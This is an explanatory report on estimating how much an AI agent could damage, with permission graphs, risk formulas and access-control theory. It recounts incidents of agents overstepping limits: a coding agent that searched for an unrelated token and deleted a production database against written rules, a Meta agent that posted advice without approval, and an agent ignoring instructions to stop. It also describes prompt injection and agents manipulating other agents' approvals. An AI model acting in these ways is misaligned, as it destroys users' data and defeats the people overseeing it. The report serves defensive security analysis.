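# Estimating the reach of an erroneous or compromised autonomous agent

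## Agents, credentials and one deleted database

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through other software. Companies use agents to write and deploy code, answer customers and manage servers. An agent can also do damage, such as deleting the wrong file or sending a customer's records to a stranger, either by mistake or because an attacker has gained control of it. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has reason to estimate beforehand its reach (how much it could affect, which security engineers often call its "blast radius") and how much of the damage they could undo.

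### How an agent acts

The model only takes in and produces text, and a program around it carries out the actions. The program sends the model a task and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with either ordinary prose or a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to take one action, such as sending an email or running a command. The program executes the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which then produces the next call. The loop ends when the model stops requesting actions or someone interrupts it. A coding agent may repeat this loop many times on a single task with nobody watching the steps in between.

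Some tools let an agent do only one thing, such as read one calendar. A terminal, which coding agents commonly have, lets it do whatever a typed command can do on that machine. Unless someone has restricted the terminal, that includes opening any file the user can open and sending requests to services across the internet.

Those services need to identify who is making each request. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* separates the principal (the person, script or agent that acts), the credential and the policy. A credential is a secret or token that proves to a system who is making a request and what they may do. The policy is a set of permissions, each allowing an action on a resource, such as deleting storage in a given project. Many services use bearer tokens, long strings of characters that work for whoever sends them. A server cannot tell from a valid bearer token alone whether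 the sender is the token's owner, the owner's agent or a thief.

A token's permissions can also depend on the user who authorizes it. According to *Scopes and User Consent*, a documentation page from the cloud hosting company Railway, the scope an application requests is only the maximum the token can have. If the application requests administrator access but the user is an ordinary member, the token carries member-level access.

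The standard advice is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. Railway tells developers, "Choose the narrowest token that does the job". This is easy to follow for a script that makes the same call every night, because its author can list what the call needs. It is harder for an agent, because nobody has listed its steps in advance and a broad token means fewer interruptions.

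### Error and compromise

An erroneous agent does harm without an attacker. The model may misread the task, mistake what an identifier refers to, or try to clear away an obstacle when a person would have stopped and asked.

A compromised agent is one whose instructions, credentials or software an attacker controls. The simplest way to gain control is to steal a token. An attacker who copies one from a laptop, a log or a public code repository can call the service without going through the agent.

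Another route is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will process. The owner's task, a web page and an incoming email all reach the model as text, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat only the task as instructions. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a page, and the page contains a line telling the agent to send the contents of a password file to some address. The model may produce the tool call that does so, even though the attacker has not broken into any system.

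An attacker can also alter the software by changing a package the agent installs, a tool it calls or the program that runs its loop. The calls may then do something other than what is described, even if the owner's instructions are sound.

A server that receives the same call with the same token deletes the same data, whether the call results from an agent's mistake or comes from a criminal. The cause matters afterwards, when someone has to decide what to shut off and what to trust.

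### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It hosted its production database, the live one with customers' real records, on Railway. It also had a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database.

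Jer Crane, the company's founder, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. Crane wrote that the agent was doing routine work in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a block of storage that keeps its contents when a service restarts. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.

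The agent then sent a single request from the command line. The request contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier, a string of characters that does not show whether the volume belongs to staging or to production. The request went through without a confirmation step. The deletion took nine seconds by Crane's account. It also erased the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

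The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane describes spending the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. The payment processor Stripe was still billing firms that had signed up recently, but their accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

PocketOS had given the agent written rules, and Cursor supplies its own. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken, including a ban on destructive git commands unless the user requests them, and added that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession", which press coverage emphasized, is weak evidence about the cause. A model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, and that explanation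 need not describe the process that led to the call. The session log, which Crane later went through on screen for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, is a better record of the sequence of events. The confession does suggest that the rules were part of the text the model was working from, and that they did not prevent the call. Crane reasonably concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, likewise calls the incident an access control failure.

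### Railway's version

Railway responded in a blog post the following week. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* agrees with the founder on the central facts. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume through Railway's API, the interface through which programs send requests to Railway. The API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The same deletion in Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

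The accounts differ on the backups. In his post, Crane treats everything newer than three months as gone and speculates that Railway might have no way to recover it. Abdelwahab reports that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not the customer has set up any backups, and that the deletion had cascaded in a way that made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway recovered the database. Leib (2026) reports for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane, the founder, announced on the Sunday that the data was back, and that both he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it was restored 30 minutes after the two made contact.

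So the most serious claim in the original post, which millions of people have seen, turned out to be false, though Crane could not have known that when he wrote it. The 30-minute figure also makes Railway's response look somewhat faster than it was, because it is counted from the conversation with Cooper rather than from the deletion. Crane says he alerted the company publicly within ten minutes, and more than 30 hours later he still had no answer on whether recovery was possible.

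They also disagree about tokens. Railway's *Public API* lists an account token, which can do anything its owner can do in every workspace, a workspace token, and a project token, which works only for one environment within one project. Crane's claim that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so that every token is "effectively root" (all-powerful), is therefore too strong. The token in the file was an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice of type obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

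But his remark that "the right scope existed" is also open to doubt. PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains. If those domains belonged to the live service, the narrowest suitable token would have been a project token for production, and none of the listed token types separates permission to change a domain from permission to delete a volume. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, another customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token, and the accepted answer was that Railway has none. The answer also recommended written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, but PocketOS had relied on written instructions too.

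Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volume deletions through the API now take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. According to Abdelwahab, the company also delayed the deletion of the backups.

### What could the agent affect?

Someone at PocketOS who had tried to estimate the agent's reach on the Thursday would probably have started from its task, which was in staging. Its actual reach depended on a file unrelated to the task and on a token whose powers Crane says he did not know. Once the agent could open that file, it could do whatever the token allowed, and an account token allows every API action open to its owner. The agent deleted one volume, but according to Railway's description of its tokens, it could have deleted the others in the account too.

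Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, also quoted by ITPro, argues that an agent needs its own account with its own minimal permissions. That is sensible but would not have been enough here, because the owner's token would still have been in a file that the agent could read. Railway's MCP server, a connector that offers agents a fixed set of tools and keeps tokens off the disk, leaves a similar gap. It restricts only the calls that go through it, so an agent that also has a terminal and a stray token can send the request that the PocketOS agent sent. This weakens Abdelwahab's claim that with this server "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

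### What could be undone?

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made the same API call on the wrong volume and lost a production database. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer (antjanlaban, 2026) asked whether any snapshot from Railway's infrastructure might survive. A Railway employee replied that the call performs "an immediate, permanent deletion", and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. Less than two weeks later, Railway restored a volume that the same operation had deleted. The employee may have been describing how the API call behaved without considering the offsite copies, or those copies may have been no help in that case. Abdelwahab's post does not show which is true. Either way, a customer could not have learned from the API alone whether a deletion was final, because that depended on whether copies existed elsewhere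 and whether someone at the provider looked for them.

Recovery also depended on how the data was lost. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, described losing bookings and financial records to a command that emptied the database but left the volume intact. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same. Another forum participant replied that Railway could not reverse individual database commands unless the customer had made backups. The new 48-hour delay would not have helped either, because nobody had deleted a volume.

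Even a complete restoration recovers only the data. PocketOS had its records back on Sunday, but its customers had already spent Saturday without them.

### What would replacing the token have achieved?

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and invalidating the old one, and it is a usual first response to a leaked secret. Revocation means invalidating a credential before it expires, with or without a replacement. If Crane had rotated the token as soon as he noticed the deletion, the database would still have been gone, because the call had already run. But rotation would have blocked further calls with the old token, which would have been useful because that token could delete much else.

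It would have blocked them only while there was no other token for the agent to find. Replacing a copied token shuts out a thief who cannot also get at the replacement. But the PocketOS agent was working on the company's own files, so a new token with the same powers, saved in the same place, would have been as available to it as the old one.

Rotating the token before the incident might have done more, but only if the new token had a narrower scope or a shorter life. A project token for staging would not have worked on the production volume. A short-lived token might have expired before the agent found it in the file. The sample response in Railway's *Login and Tokens* shows an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds. If the agent had found such a token while it was still valid, it could still have carried out the deletion, which took nine seconds.

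## What it means for something to be within an agent's reach

The PocketOS agent had permissions on one machine, could have deleted anything in a hosting account, and deleted one volume. An agent's permissions are easy to look up, but an estimate of the harm it could do has to cover everything it could delete, whether or not it does.

### Access, reach and damage

Granted access is what an agent's own permissions allow it to do directly. Reach is everything the agent could affect, directly or through further steps. Realised damage is what it did affect in a particular incident or test. A mailing-list exchange between Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026) includes an example of how access and reach differ. A person who has permission to call a service that updates a database can change what the database contains, even without permission to open it.

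The distinction is older than AI agents. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro call the two sides permission and authority. In their example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. His authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions (Alice can read the file and can talk to Bob) and behaviour (Alice passes the text on), so a list of Bob's own permissions does not show it.

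Reach is authority in this sense, applied to an agent. Let s be the current state of all the systems involved. A sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is open to the agent if the systems would carry out a₁ in state s, a₂ in the state after a₁, and so on. Reach is the set of all effects of such sequences, including the effects of whatever other programs and people do in response. Granted access covers only the direct effects of single actions that the agent may take in state s, while realised damage comes from the one sequence that ran. The definition includes the state because an action can change what the agent can do next, as when it reads a file containing a token.

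### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad an effect would be. An agent may be able to reach ten thousand temporary files and one customer database, but damage to the database would be worse. Published severity ratings often combine several factors. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), for example, rates agent failures by the scope of the possible harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy at the time and the chance of detecting the problem before harm occurs. Of these, only scope is close to reach. The paper describes its ratings as illustrative judgements without empirical validation.

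Risk, unlike reach, takes probability into account. Most of the definitions in NIST's *risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, make risk a function of the harm an event would cause and its likelihood. The simplest version multiplies the severity of each effect by its probability and adds up the results. Replacing the model with one that makes half as many mistakes would roughly halve the risk from mistakes but leave the reach unchanged. Removing a forgotten token from the disk would reduce the reach.

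A metric can carry the name of risk and still leave probability out. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, propose scoring each action before an agent takes it:

R = max(r_conf, r_rev, r_scope)

Here r_conf is the sensitivity of the data, r_rev is how hard the action is to reverse, and r_scope is the "cascade impact scope", which Shi and colleagues also call the blast radius. The scope score is low for an action confined to one user's session and high for one that can affect global settings, critical infrastructure or a system shared by many customers. R deliberately ignores likelihood, so in NIST's terms it is nearer to severity than to risk. Shi and colleagues then take a separate score for how far the system can trust the agent's current information and plan, divide it by R, and allow the action only if the result is above a threshold.

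Impact scope applies to a single action, whereas reach covers everything an agent might do in sequence. The survey points to several ways of measuring scope. One counts all the resources a subject can get to in a graph of permissions, which comes close to measuring reach. Another, for agents that use standard tool connectors, relies on the agent's perceived authority over the resources in its current context. This is a poor way to estimate the impact of mistakes, because an agent that confuses production with staging perceives less authority than it has.

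### Two harmless permissions

The definition of reach has to cover sequences of actions, because permissions can combine to allow harm that none of them allows alone. Suppose an agent may read a company's stored passwords and may send email. With both permissions, it can email the passwords to anyone. If it had no way to send anything out, the passwords would stay inside the company, and if it could send email but had no secrets, it could send embarrassing messages but could not leak a password. An assessor who examines the permissions one at a time and adds up the results will therefore miss the leak.

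*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes such actions as "individually safe but collectively dangerous". It recommends nested containment, such as a sandbox with network restrictions and spending caps, to limit the damage any single action can cause. But limiting single actions does not help here unless a layer also stops the sequence of actions, for instance by blocking email to outside addresses.

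The best-known combination is the one in Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection can make it send the data to an attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should be able to do at most two of the following in a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally.

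An agent with only two of the properties can still make a damaging mistake. For example, an agent that has never processed hostile text can attach the wrong file to an email. Meta's examples of compliant designs include a coding agent that can change production systems but takes in only filtered data. That agent could still delete a production database by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

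### Advice that a person follows

In March 2026, The Information reported that an agent had set off a major security alert at Meta. An engineer had used the in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, according to The Verge's report, as carried by TechYes' *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* (2026).

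The answer contained inaccurate information. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) recounts that the employee who had asked the question acted on it, and engineers gained unauthorized access to sensitive company and user data. The access lasted almost two hours in most accounts and over two hours in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

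The agent was nearly read-only. It could study a question and post a reply, and nothing in the reports suggests that it could change who had access to user data. Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, quotes a company spokesperson who stressed that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. That may be a fair point about blame, but the data was still within the agent's reach. The agent's advice changed who could see the data because an engineer carried it out, just as Bob could read Alice's file because Alice passed it on. Miller and Shapiro's definition is about programs, but if reach excluded effects that depend on people, an agent that only gives advice could never do any harm.

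An agent's reach includes what people might do after reading its output. In practice, that reach is limited by who sees the output, what those people can change, and what checks stand between the advice and the change. Posting to the forum enlarged the audience from one engineer to everyone who used it. If Meta had required a second person to approve the change, the reach would have been smaller.

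Nik Kairinos of the AI safety company RAIDS AI told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" and only needed a human to trust its output. This is mostly right, but the agent also needed to be able to post. An employee told The Information that other security issues contributed to the breach.

The incident also shows that an agent's reach can exceed the damage it actually does. For about two hours, people had access to data they should not have been able to see. Meta says that no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access. An assessor who judged the agent by its known damage would conclude it was fairly safe.

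### Permissions the agent never uses

Suppose an agent has permission to delete customer records but, according to six months of logs, has never deleted one. The records are within its reach for as long as it holds that permission, so an estimate of reach should include deletion. The logs are evidence about how likely a deletion is, so they belong in an estimate of risk.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with the card game Solitaire, which runs with all of its user's authority on ordinary operating systems. It could search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. People trust that it won't because its code is written to do something else. There is less reason to trust an agent in this way. Shi and colleagues note that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, depending on the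 text it is processing. Six months without an incident is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than of how a card game will.

Another of Miller and Shapiro's examples helps explain why agents hold so many permissions they never use. The Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, which has the same result, the user's shell opens both files and hands them over, so the program needs access to nothing else. A coding agent with a terminal is like `cp`, because it receives a task in words and has to find the files itself. An owner could hand over only the files a task requires, but then the agent could do only tasks whose files the owner can identify beforehand.

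### Permissions the agent could obtain

An agent can also gain permissions it did not start with, as the PocketOS agent did with the hosting token. A definition that covered only an agent's initial permissions would have left out the entire hosting account.

Miller and Shapiro observe that nobody can generally predict whether an agent will eventually gain permission to read a file, but a conservative analysis can give a reliable "no" or "maybe". An estimate of reach should include everything for which the answer is "maybe". *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016), a later attempt to formalize these notions, accordingly distinguishes current bounds from eventual ones.

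It is hard to decide where an agent's reach ends. A colleague might grant the agent more access if it asked, or an undiscovered flaw might let it out of its sandbox. Miller and Shapiro draw a boundary between a base system, which enforces the rules, and the programs running on it, which can act only within those rules. They also set aside hidden channels that bypass the rules. An estimate of an agent's reach needs a similar boundary, stated as an assumption such as "the sandbox holds and the hosting provider checks tokens correctly". Without one, almost everything might be within reach. The assumption should appear next to the estimate, since the estimate no longer holds if the sandbox fails.

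### Treating the agent as malicious

Once an assessor has settled what counts, there is still the question of which behaviour to assume. One answer is to compute reach as if the agent were malicious, even if the only worry is a mistake. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list an agent's mistakes in advance.
2. A mistake can consist of any action the agent is able to take.
3. Underestimating reach costs more than overestimating it.
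4. So the estimate should include everything that a malicious agent in the same position could do.

The claim about listing mistakes has good support. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence agency, describes a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not reverse the removal. A person listing a booking assistant's possible mistakes would probably have written down booking the wrong class or day, rather than either of these actions. In guidance quoted by ASIS International, ASD and its partner agencies warn that as organisations give agents more authority, the combined risks become "increasingly difficult to predict, observe, and contain".

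Shi and colleagues offer a proof that no checker can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. If such a checker existed, one could apply it to an agent instructed to simulate a given computer program and delete the root directory if and only if that program finishes. The checker's verdict would then reveal whether the program finishes, which no general method can decide (this is the halting problem).

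Setting an upper limit on what an agent could do does not require predicting what it will do, so the conclusion that the risk cannot be quantified in advance is too strong. The proof rules out predicting the behaviour of arbitrary agents with unlimited time and memory. But if the agent has no means of deleting the root directory, it makes no difference whether the simulated program finishes. The proof is therefore a reason to calculate the worst case instead of forecasting the agent's behaviour.

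The claim that a mistake can be any action is true if "can" means only that nothing would prevent it. But some sequences of actions are very unlikely to happen by accident. An agent might mail a password file to the wrong person, but it is hard to see how it would accidentally split the file into pieces, disguise them and send them to one address over a week. The claim therefore justifies an upper limit on what an agent could do by mistake, but not an estimate of what it is likely to do.

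The estimate also depends on which parts of the system the assessor treats as malicious. According to Miller and Shapiro, an analysis based only on the arrangement of permissions implicitly assumes that all programs are hostile, which is safe but ignores programs written to restrict others. If the agent can send email only through a program that refuses outside addresses, and the agent cannot alter that program, then even a malicious agent cannot use the program to email a file to a stranger. The worst case should assume a malicious agent and tools that work as built. Written instructions to the agent should not reduce the estimate, because a malicious agent would ignore them.

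The weakest claim is that overestimating reach costs less than underestimating it. An underestimate can lead to the loss of a company's database, while an overestimate leads to restrictions that slow people down. But the slowdown is certain and the loss is only possible. Suppose a restriction costs $200 a month in lost work and would prevent a loss of $500,000. It saves money on average only if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 2,500 a month. Whether overestimating costs less therefore depends on the probability of the loss, which reach doesn't include. Excessive caution can also reduce safety. Meta's discussion of its rule mentions users who blindly confirm a warning, and people who see warnings all day are more likely to do that.

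### When every agent looks catastrophic

The argument shows that someone should know the worst case, but not that the worst case is useful for comparing agents. If a firm has forty coding agents on developers' laptops, each with a terminal and an internet connection, the answer to whether an agent could destroy the production database or leak the customer list is "maybe" for nearly all of them. That doesn't help a security team with time to fix only five decide where to start.

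The same thing happens in Shi and colleagues' formula. They give sending an email as an example of an action with the maximum irreversibility score. Since R equals the highest of its three component scores, every email gets the maximum R, and an email inviting someone to lunch scores as high as deleting a production database.

One reply is to report both the worst case and the most that plausible errors could affect. Plausible errors include working in the wrong environment, writing to the wrong recipient, or applying a command to a whole folder instead of one file. Miller and Shapiro provide a close precedent, though they were not trying to rank agents. They distinguish a bound on authority derived from the arrangement of permissions alone from a tighter bound that also accounts for how some of the programs behave.

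Suppose one agent drafts marketing copy on a laptop that also holds an administrator's token, in a folder the agent has no reason to open. Another agent updates the production database every day. In the worst case, either could destroy the database. But a plausible error by the copywriting agent would ruin some drafts, while the database agent could wipe the database with one wrong identifier, so the team should deal with the database agent first.

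This is a good way to decide what to work on first, but a bad way to decide which permissions an agent may keep. Before April 2026, the PocketOS agent would probably have looked like the copywriter, because few people would have listed "searches unrelated files for a token" among its plausible errors. The second figure depends on such a list, and the reason for considering the worst case was that these lists are incomplete. Moving the administrator's token off the copywriter's laptop also takes little effort, so it needn't wait until someone can plausibly explain how the agent would find it.

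### Can a mistake do more damage than an attack?

An attacker who fully controls an agent can do at least as much harm as the agent's worst mistake would, because the attacker could order the agent to make the same calls. An attacker who has stolen only one of the agent's tokens may be able to do less than the agent can.

Realised damage is different, because most attackers want something. Someone who breaks into a mailbox to read it has good reason to leave the messages where they are, and a thief gains by avoiding notice. Neither motive restrains a malfunctioning agent. Landymore describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an agent control of her computer, and it nearly wiped out her inbox despite her instructions to stop. The Decoder reports that code changes made by agents contributed to a 13-hour outage of an Amazon Web Services tool in December 2025.

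Shi and colleagues reconstruct a case in which an agent's conspicuous behaviour caused the harm. In December 2025, the Doubao AI Phone, which has an agent built into its system software, reportedly caused services such as WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts. Users had asked the agent to grab tickets in flash sales. In the reconstruction, it tapped the screen every 50 milliseconds, which triggered the services' defences against bots. A criminal who wanted to use the accounts would have tapped more slowly to avoid detection. An agent's reach has to include the reactions of other systems, because this agent caused the freezes without needing permission to freeze an account.

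When information is exposed, an attacker usually does more damage than a malfunctioning agent. At Meta, the people who gained access to the data were the company's own engineers, and there is no evidence that any of them exploited it. An attacker would have known what to look for and could have copied it quietly for much longer than two hours. Some attackers also set out to destroy things, and they have no more reason to spare the data than a malfunctioning agent does. These few incidents cannot establish whether errors or attacks do more damage overall, but they are evidence against treating the plausible-error figure as the milder one, particularly for deletions and outages.

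## Tracing reach through permissions and stored credentials

An agent's reach consists of the effects of every sequence of actions it could take. There are too many sequences to list, so an assessor can instead draw a graph of what gives access to what and find everything connected to the agent. Security researchers have long used such graphs to work out how far a human intruder could get, and most of the method also applies to agents.

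### Drawing the graph

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the agent's credentials. These include the tokens its owner gave it, any account already logged in on its machine, and any secret in a file it can open.
2. Draw a node for each identity (a user account, a token or another agent), each system and each store of data.
3. Draw an arrow from X to Y wherever someone who controls X could use, read, change or disrupt Y.
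4. Start at the agent and mark every node that an arrow leads to. Then follow the arrows out of those nodes, and continue until there is nothing new to mark.

The marked nodes are the agent's reach. Some arrows represent ordinary access, such as a token that opens a ticket system. Others run from a place to a credential that someone can read there, such as from a log file to the password it contains. An arrow also runs from an agent to any other agent it can hand work to. The last kind runs from a service to the services that depend on it. If an online shop needs a login service, the arrow runs from the login service to the shop, because breaking the login service breaks the shop.

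Arrows to stored credentials are easy to leave out because a file's permissions show who may open it, but not that it contains a password. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with services that can create credentials or pass them on. An agent that can't delete a backup snapshot directly may still be able to get it deleted through such a service, so a list of what the agent can do "must follow those delegation edges".

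It also helps to draw separate nodes for reading something and deleting it. An agent that diagnoses failed software releases may need to check when the last backup succeeded, but it doesn't need to delete backups. If the graph has only one node for backups, the agent reaches it with either permission, so removing the delete permission doesn't change the graph.

### Arrows that need two conditions

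Some access requires two things at once. A database may accept a password only from computers on the company's network, so a stolen password is useless elsewhere. If an assessor draws separate arrows to the database from the password and the network, the search will mark the database as reachable once it reaches either one, which overstates the agent's reach. Leaving out both arrows understates the reach of an agent that has both the password and network access.

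Attack trees, diagrams of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal, handle this with two kinds of node. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, define a function S(v), which is 1 if an attack reaches node v and 0 if it does not. For a node v with conditions v₁ and v₂:

- S(v) = S(v₁) ∧ S(v₂) if v needs both conditions (an AND node)
- S(v) = S(v₁) ∨ S(v₂) if either is enough (an OR node)

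Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga count the damage at every node an attack reaches, even if the attacker never achieves the final goal. In their example, an attacker can stop a factory's production with a cyberattack or by destroying a robot, which requires both forcing a door and placing a bomb. Forcing the door alone does $10,000 of damage. Doing both costs the factory $310,000 for the door, the robot and the lost production. This way of counting also applies to agents, because an agent that finds a production password and pastes it into a public ticket has done harm even if it never opens the database.

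The search needs a small change to handle AND nodes. It marks an AND node once all its conditions are marked, and it rechecks the waiting nodes after each new mark. It always finishes because it never removes a mark.

Requiring two conditions gives little protection if the agent can satisfy both. For example, if a deployment needs approval from a second agent that reads what the first agent writes, the first may be able to persuade the second to approve it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) calls this "decision manipulation" and flags any pair of agents in which one depends on the other's approval and can also influence it.

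### A worked example

Suppose an agent that handles bug reports has one token for the ticket system and another for the staging environment. Staging contains a read-only copy of the code repository, and one of the repository's configuration files contains an infrastructure token. Anyone with that token can create or delete resources throughout the company's hosting account, including the production database of 200,000 customer records and its backups.

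| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Ticket system | The agent has a ticket token |
| Agent | Staging | The agent has a staging token |
| Staging | Repository | Staging has a copy of the code |
| Repository | Infrastructure token | A configuration file contains it |
| Infrastructure token | Staging | The token covers the whole account |
| Infrastructure token | Production database | The token covers the whole account |
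| Infrastructure token | Backups | The token covers the whole account |

The search marks the ticket system and staging first, then the repository, then the infrastructure token, and finally the production database and the backups. The agent reaches all six nodes and the 200,000 records, although neither of its own tokens works in production. The backups contain copies of the same records, so they don't add to the count. They still matter to the estimate because an agent that can delete both the database and the backups could leave the company with no copy.

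Suppose the company revokes the infrastructure token and replaces it with one that works only in staging. The arrows to the production database and the backups disappear. The agent can still find the token, but it now gives access only to an environment the agent could already use. The agent's reach falls from six nodes to four, and from 200,000 production records to none.

This result depends on the copy of the repository being read-only. If the agent could write to the repository, and the production servers automatically installed whatever code was in it, the agent could add a command that deletes the records. The servers would run the command with their own database password, so the new limit on the infrastructure token would not prevent the deletion. An assessor should therefore repeat the whole search after each change, because removing one arrow does not guarantee that everything behind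 it is safe.

The graph can also support an estimate of risk if the assessor attaches probabilities to it. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that, over a year, an error takes the agent along the arrow from the original infrastructure token to the production database. The expected number of records reached is then:

0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000 records a year

After the change it is zero, because there is no arrow to follow. The figure of 10,000 is useful for comparing this agent with others, but it is an average. In this simple model, the agent reaches no records in 19 years out of 20 and all of them in the other. The estimate also depends on the probability of 0.05, which in practice will often be a guess. If the true probability is 0.01, the expected number is only 2,000.

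*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) extends the calculation to every place where something could go wrong:

expected impact = Σₓ p(x) × (total weight of the services reachable from x)

Here p(x) is the probability that an attacker compromises x, and each service has a weight for its importance. The formula counts a service once for each point from which an attacker could reach it. For example, if a contractor's laptop also contains the infrastructure token and has the same 0.05 probability of compromise, the formula gives 20,000 records. If the two compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the expected number of distinct records is 19,500. The difference is small here, but with probabilities of 0.5 the formula would give 200,000 instead of 150,000. The formula still supports the sensible design rule that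 the identities most likely to fail should control little of value.

### Is there always an answer?

The example assumes that the arrows stay fixed while the agent acts. In real systems, people and programs create accounts, issue tokens and grant permissions, and each of these actions can add arrows. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that there is no general way to tell who could eventually gain which right.

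An access matrix represents a system as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a program, each column is something a subject might have rights over, and each cell lists the rights that subject has over that thing. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command checks that a user owns a file and then enters "read" in a friend's cell for that file. The question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right in a cell that did not have it before.

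The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on the square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and internal state. The commands move these rights as the machine would move along its tape, and create a new subject when the machine needs more tape. One particular right appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No method can decide in general whether a Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide in general whether a right will spread.

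An assessor who cannot predict what an agent will do can still ask what it could do at worst. Harrison and colleagues show that no single method can answer this question for all systems, but they caution that it may still be possible to answer it for a particular system.

Harrison and colleagues looked at two restrictions. If no command can create anything, the question can be answered, but finding the answer can take an impractically long time. The question can also be answered if each command makes only one change to the table, but they call such systems "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected a faulty assumption in the proof for one-change systems, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

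The take-grant model is a more useful exception. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes its four rules for changing a graph of permissions:

- Take: if X has the "take" right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has.
- Grant: if X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has.
- Create: X can create a new node and have any rights over it.
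- Remove: X can give up rights it has.

If an agent can take rights from a deployment account that can write to production, the agent can acquire the right to write to production. Whether one node can ever gain a right over another can be tested by searching the graph for certain paths of take and grant arrows, in time proportional to the size of the graph. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) presented this method a year after the undecidability proof. The method works even though users can create any number of new nodes.

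The tradeoff is that the model describes only simple systems. Anyone with the grant right can pass on every permission they have, so the model can't represent someone who can share permission to read but not permission to delete.

One of its results applies directly to agents that delegate to each other. If two subjects cooperate, rights can travel in either direction along a take or grant arrow between them. An attacker who controls both agents can make them cooperate, so an assessor should draw delegation as going both ways. Parisel also draws messages between agents as going both ways, because an agent that only sends tasks to an assistant still receives text replies, which may contain a prompt injection.

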